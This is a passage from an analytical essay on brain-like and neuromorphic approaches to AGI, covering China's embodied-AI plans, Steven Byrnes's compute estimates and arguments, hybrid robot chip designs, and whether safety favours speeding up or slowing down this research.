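The later study, *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), covers the whole country and lists government plans from 2023 onwards, along with innovation centres in at least eight cities. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 aims for some 10,000 embodied robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). One Beijing district already had 297 embodied-AI companies. Research output was comparatively small, with fewer than 200 papers credited to the top 12 institutions.

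The official documents often use brain terms, calling for robots with a "brain" for decisions and a "cerebellum" for movement. But in its 2023 guidelines for humanoids, the industry ministry specified a brain "based on large artificial intelligence models". The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo likewise expects a large language model to serve as the robot's brain. When Beijing's government listed new paths to general AI in 2023, it named embodied intelligence and brain-like intelligence separately. Huang Tiejun, the founder of a leading Beijing AI institute, also distinguishes embodied models from brain emulation, and both from models trained on large amounts of data.

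Most of this investment therefore supports deep learning's lead in robotics. The new data centres could help spiking robots too, because a recording of a person folding a shirt can help train any controller. But most such recordings come from ordinary cameras and lack the precise timing that event cameras and spiking networks handle well. Hannas and colleagues caution that embodiment won't automatically produce AGI and may only produce more useful robots.

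Even the Human Brain Project's €600 million was tiny compared with the deep-learning industry's spending. By late October 2026, five American technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, energy and other future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). A neuromorphic programme that needed its own supply chain and software would start far behind deep learning.

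### Byrnes's case for a brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI could run on ordinary chips instead of neuromorphic hardware. It would use the brain's form of reinforcement learning, which nobody has yet fully worked out. Byrnes puts the chance of ending up with brain-like AGI at well over 50%, and argued on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that it is the most plausible route.

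Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% chance that one expensive gaming computer of that year could run an AGI as able as a brilliant human scientist, at human speed. The estimate starts with the number of spikes that cross the brain's synapses each second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. If one arithmetic operation can do the work of each spike, 10¹⁴ operations a second are enough. Byrnes thinks the real requirement could be around a hundred times lower, because a program can use the brain's principles without imitating its parts. Detailed models of neurons may waste computation, just as a laptop would if it multiplied two numbers by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator instead of multiplying them directly.

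Byrnes admits he doesn't justify the factor of a hundred, and other people's estimates are much higher. The median forecast on the website Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 3,000 times Byrnes's upper figure, although the question used a lower standard of intelligence. Even that estimate wouldn't make neuromorphic chips necessary, since a data centre can exceed it.

The essay *Brain Efficiency* takes the opposing view, arguing that if brains are already close to the physical limits of efficiency, any economical AGI "necessarily becomes neuromorphic or brain-like". But the essay counts deep learning itself as a success of reverse-engineering the brain. By that definition, the brain-like route has already succeeded, and deep learning is part of it rather than a competitor. The argument also depends on energy being a large enough share of the cost to decide which design prevails,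 and the wage comparison suggests that it isn't for grid-connected machines.

Byrnes's other claim is that today's language models won't be enough. The main example in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, from early 2026, is founding a company and building it up over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. Byrnes wrote that language models fall "wildly, comically short" of this. Byrnes also doubts that billions of language models could invent language, science and a world economy from nothing in thousands of years, as people did. Byrnes blames the models' reliance on imitating people, which doesn't let them work out much beyond what people already know.

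Results since then have weakened the argument. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for the company's newest public model. A freelance project takes far less planning than building a company, so Byrnes's example still stands, but "comically short" now looks less accurate.

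Mathematics is harder to reconcile with the claim about imitation. In October 2026 an OpenAI system proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Mathematicians and physicists had tried to prove this for decades. A committee of outside experts accepted the result, though in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues objected that the proof didn't properly credit earlier human work. Byrnes could fairly reply that a computer can check a proof at every step, which gives a system something to learn from, whereas a business plan may take years to fail. But developers are trying to close that gap with more reinforcement learning, and it isn't an obvious limit on deep learning.

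Byrnes is unconvinced that intelligence needs a body, an idea that motivates much of the Chinese work. The Irish author and poet Christopher Nolan, for example, won acclaim despite being quadriplegic all his life. If some aspect of having a body does matter, Byrnes suggests, engineers can give an AGI a virtual body or a real robot. On this view, a brain-like AGI might use a robot, but robotics wouldn't be the way to develop the AGI.

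Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but concedes that it could come earlier or later. If deep learning continues at its recent pace, a separate method may not arrive first even if it takes only 5 years. However, fast progress also gives researchers better tools, and AI systems that can prove famous theorems might help them find the brain's learning algorithm. Brain-like AGI would then be a successor to deep learning, and Byrnes's worries about its goals would still apply.

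### Neuromorphic parts in deep-learning robots

The people on Knoll's panel expected less of neuromorphic hardware, and the outcome they expected seems the most likely. They described a robot's computing in three levels. "System 0" controls movement, "System 1" quickly turns perception into action, and "System 2" handles slower reasoning. Li argued that neuromorphic chips are better where signals are sparse, but that conventional chips are better at System 2 because large models do dense calculations in which nearly every number matters.

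Touch, which the Innatera fingertip senses, is a good example. Most of the time, a robot's fingers touch nothing new, but a conventional processor keeps checking them. Knoll concluded that the first places to try neuromorphic computing are close to the sensors and in the early processing of their data.

Yang Yuxin of Black Sesame Technologies, a Chinese chip company, told the panel that neuromorphic chips could reach acceptable performance and cost in three to five years, but that full commercial use might take five to eight. Most AI developers rely on software built around Nvidia's chips, and makers of any new design have to persuade them to switch. Yang said companies will probably add parts of brain-inspired computing to existing robots as those parts become ready, without waiting for a complete system.

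A hybrid robot would get its understanding of instructions, and most of its goals, from the deep-learning part, so saving power in the fingertips wouldn't prevent mistakes such as carrying a cup to the wrong side of the kitchen. The lower levels could make the robot safer if they enforced simple limits, such as stopping an arm that meets unexpected resistance. Xu recommended backing up the main chip with a more reliable one, or having several algorithms check each other. A small spiking circuit with a fixed, well-understood job could provide that backup or check, but so could a small conventional circuit.

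### Whether to speed up or slow down the work

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared the risks of AI designed from scratch, neuromorphic AI that borrows some principles from the brain, and whole brain emulation, which simulates a particular person's brain in detail. Bostrom suspected that neuromorphic AI was the most dangerous. An emulation would begin with a known person's motives, and people who had designed an AI from scratch might understand it well enough to choose its goals. But someone could build a neuromorphic AI by copying mechanisms from the brain without knowing why they work, and the result could have human-level ability without human concern for others. Bostrom therefore worried that research on brain emulation would be risky even if a finished emulation were fairly safe, because the partial results would help people build neuromorphic AI.

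Only part of Bostrom's comparison still holds. Engineers train deep learning networks and then struggle to understand them, so deep learning isn't design in his sense, and neuromorphic AI no longer looks clearly worse in that respect. Most of the spiking systems described here fall outside Bostrom's riskiest category because their abilities come from gradient descent or from equations. Byrnes's brain-like AGI does belong in that category, since an AGI that copied the cortex's learning algorithm but none of the circuits behind compassion would be the sort of partial copy Bostrom feared.

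Some people argue for speeding up even this work. They think it would be safer to discover the algorithms for AGI early, while there are fewer powerful chips to run them on, because the change would be less sudden. Byrnes answers that if a gaming computer is enough to run AGI, the world already has far too many chips for an early discovery to help. A brain-like AGI that could run on a gaming computer would also be very hard to regulate, because governments can track giant data centres much more easily than gaming computers.

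The case for slowing research is strongest for general-purpose brain-like learning algorithms, since nobody knows what reward would make such a system safe. Research on how the brain produces social instincts should go faster if possible, because its results would be most useful before anyone has the rest of the algorithm. This research carries some of the risk that Bostrom described, but a theory of compassion adds less to a machine's abilities than a theory of the cortex does. Safety gives little reason to slow or speed up work on neuromorphic sensors and reflex controllers. They might make robots cheaper to run and so more common, but they don't bring a capable new kind of mind much closer.

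Competition with China could push governments to fund brain-inspired AI. Hannas and colleagues recommend that the United States and its allies watch China's progress more closely and consider broader approaches to AGI than scaling up language models. Closer monitoring makes sense whichever route succeeds. Funding a rival brain-like programme is harder to justify on safety grounds, because governments would have to control a second kind of AGI before they had learned to control the first.
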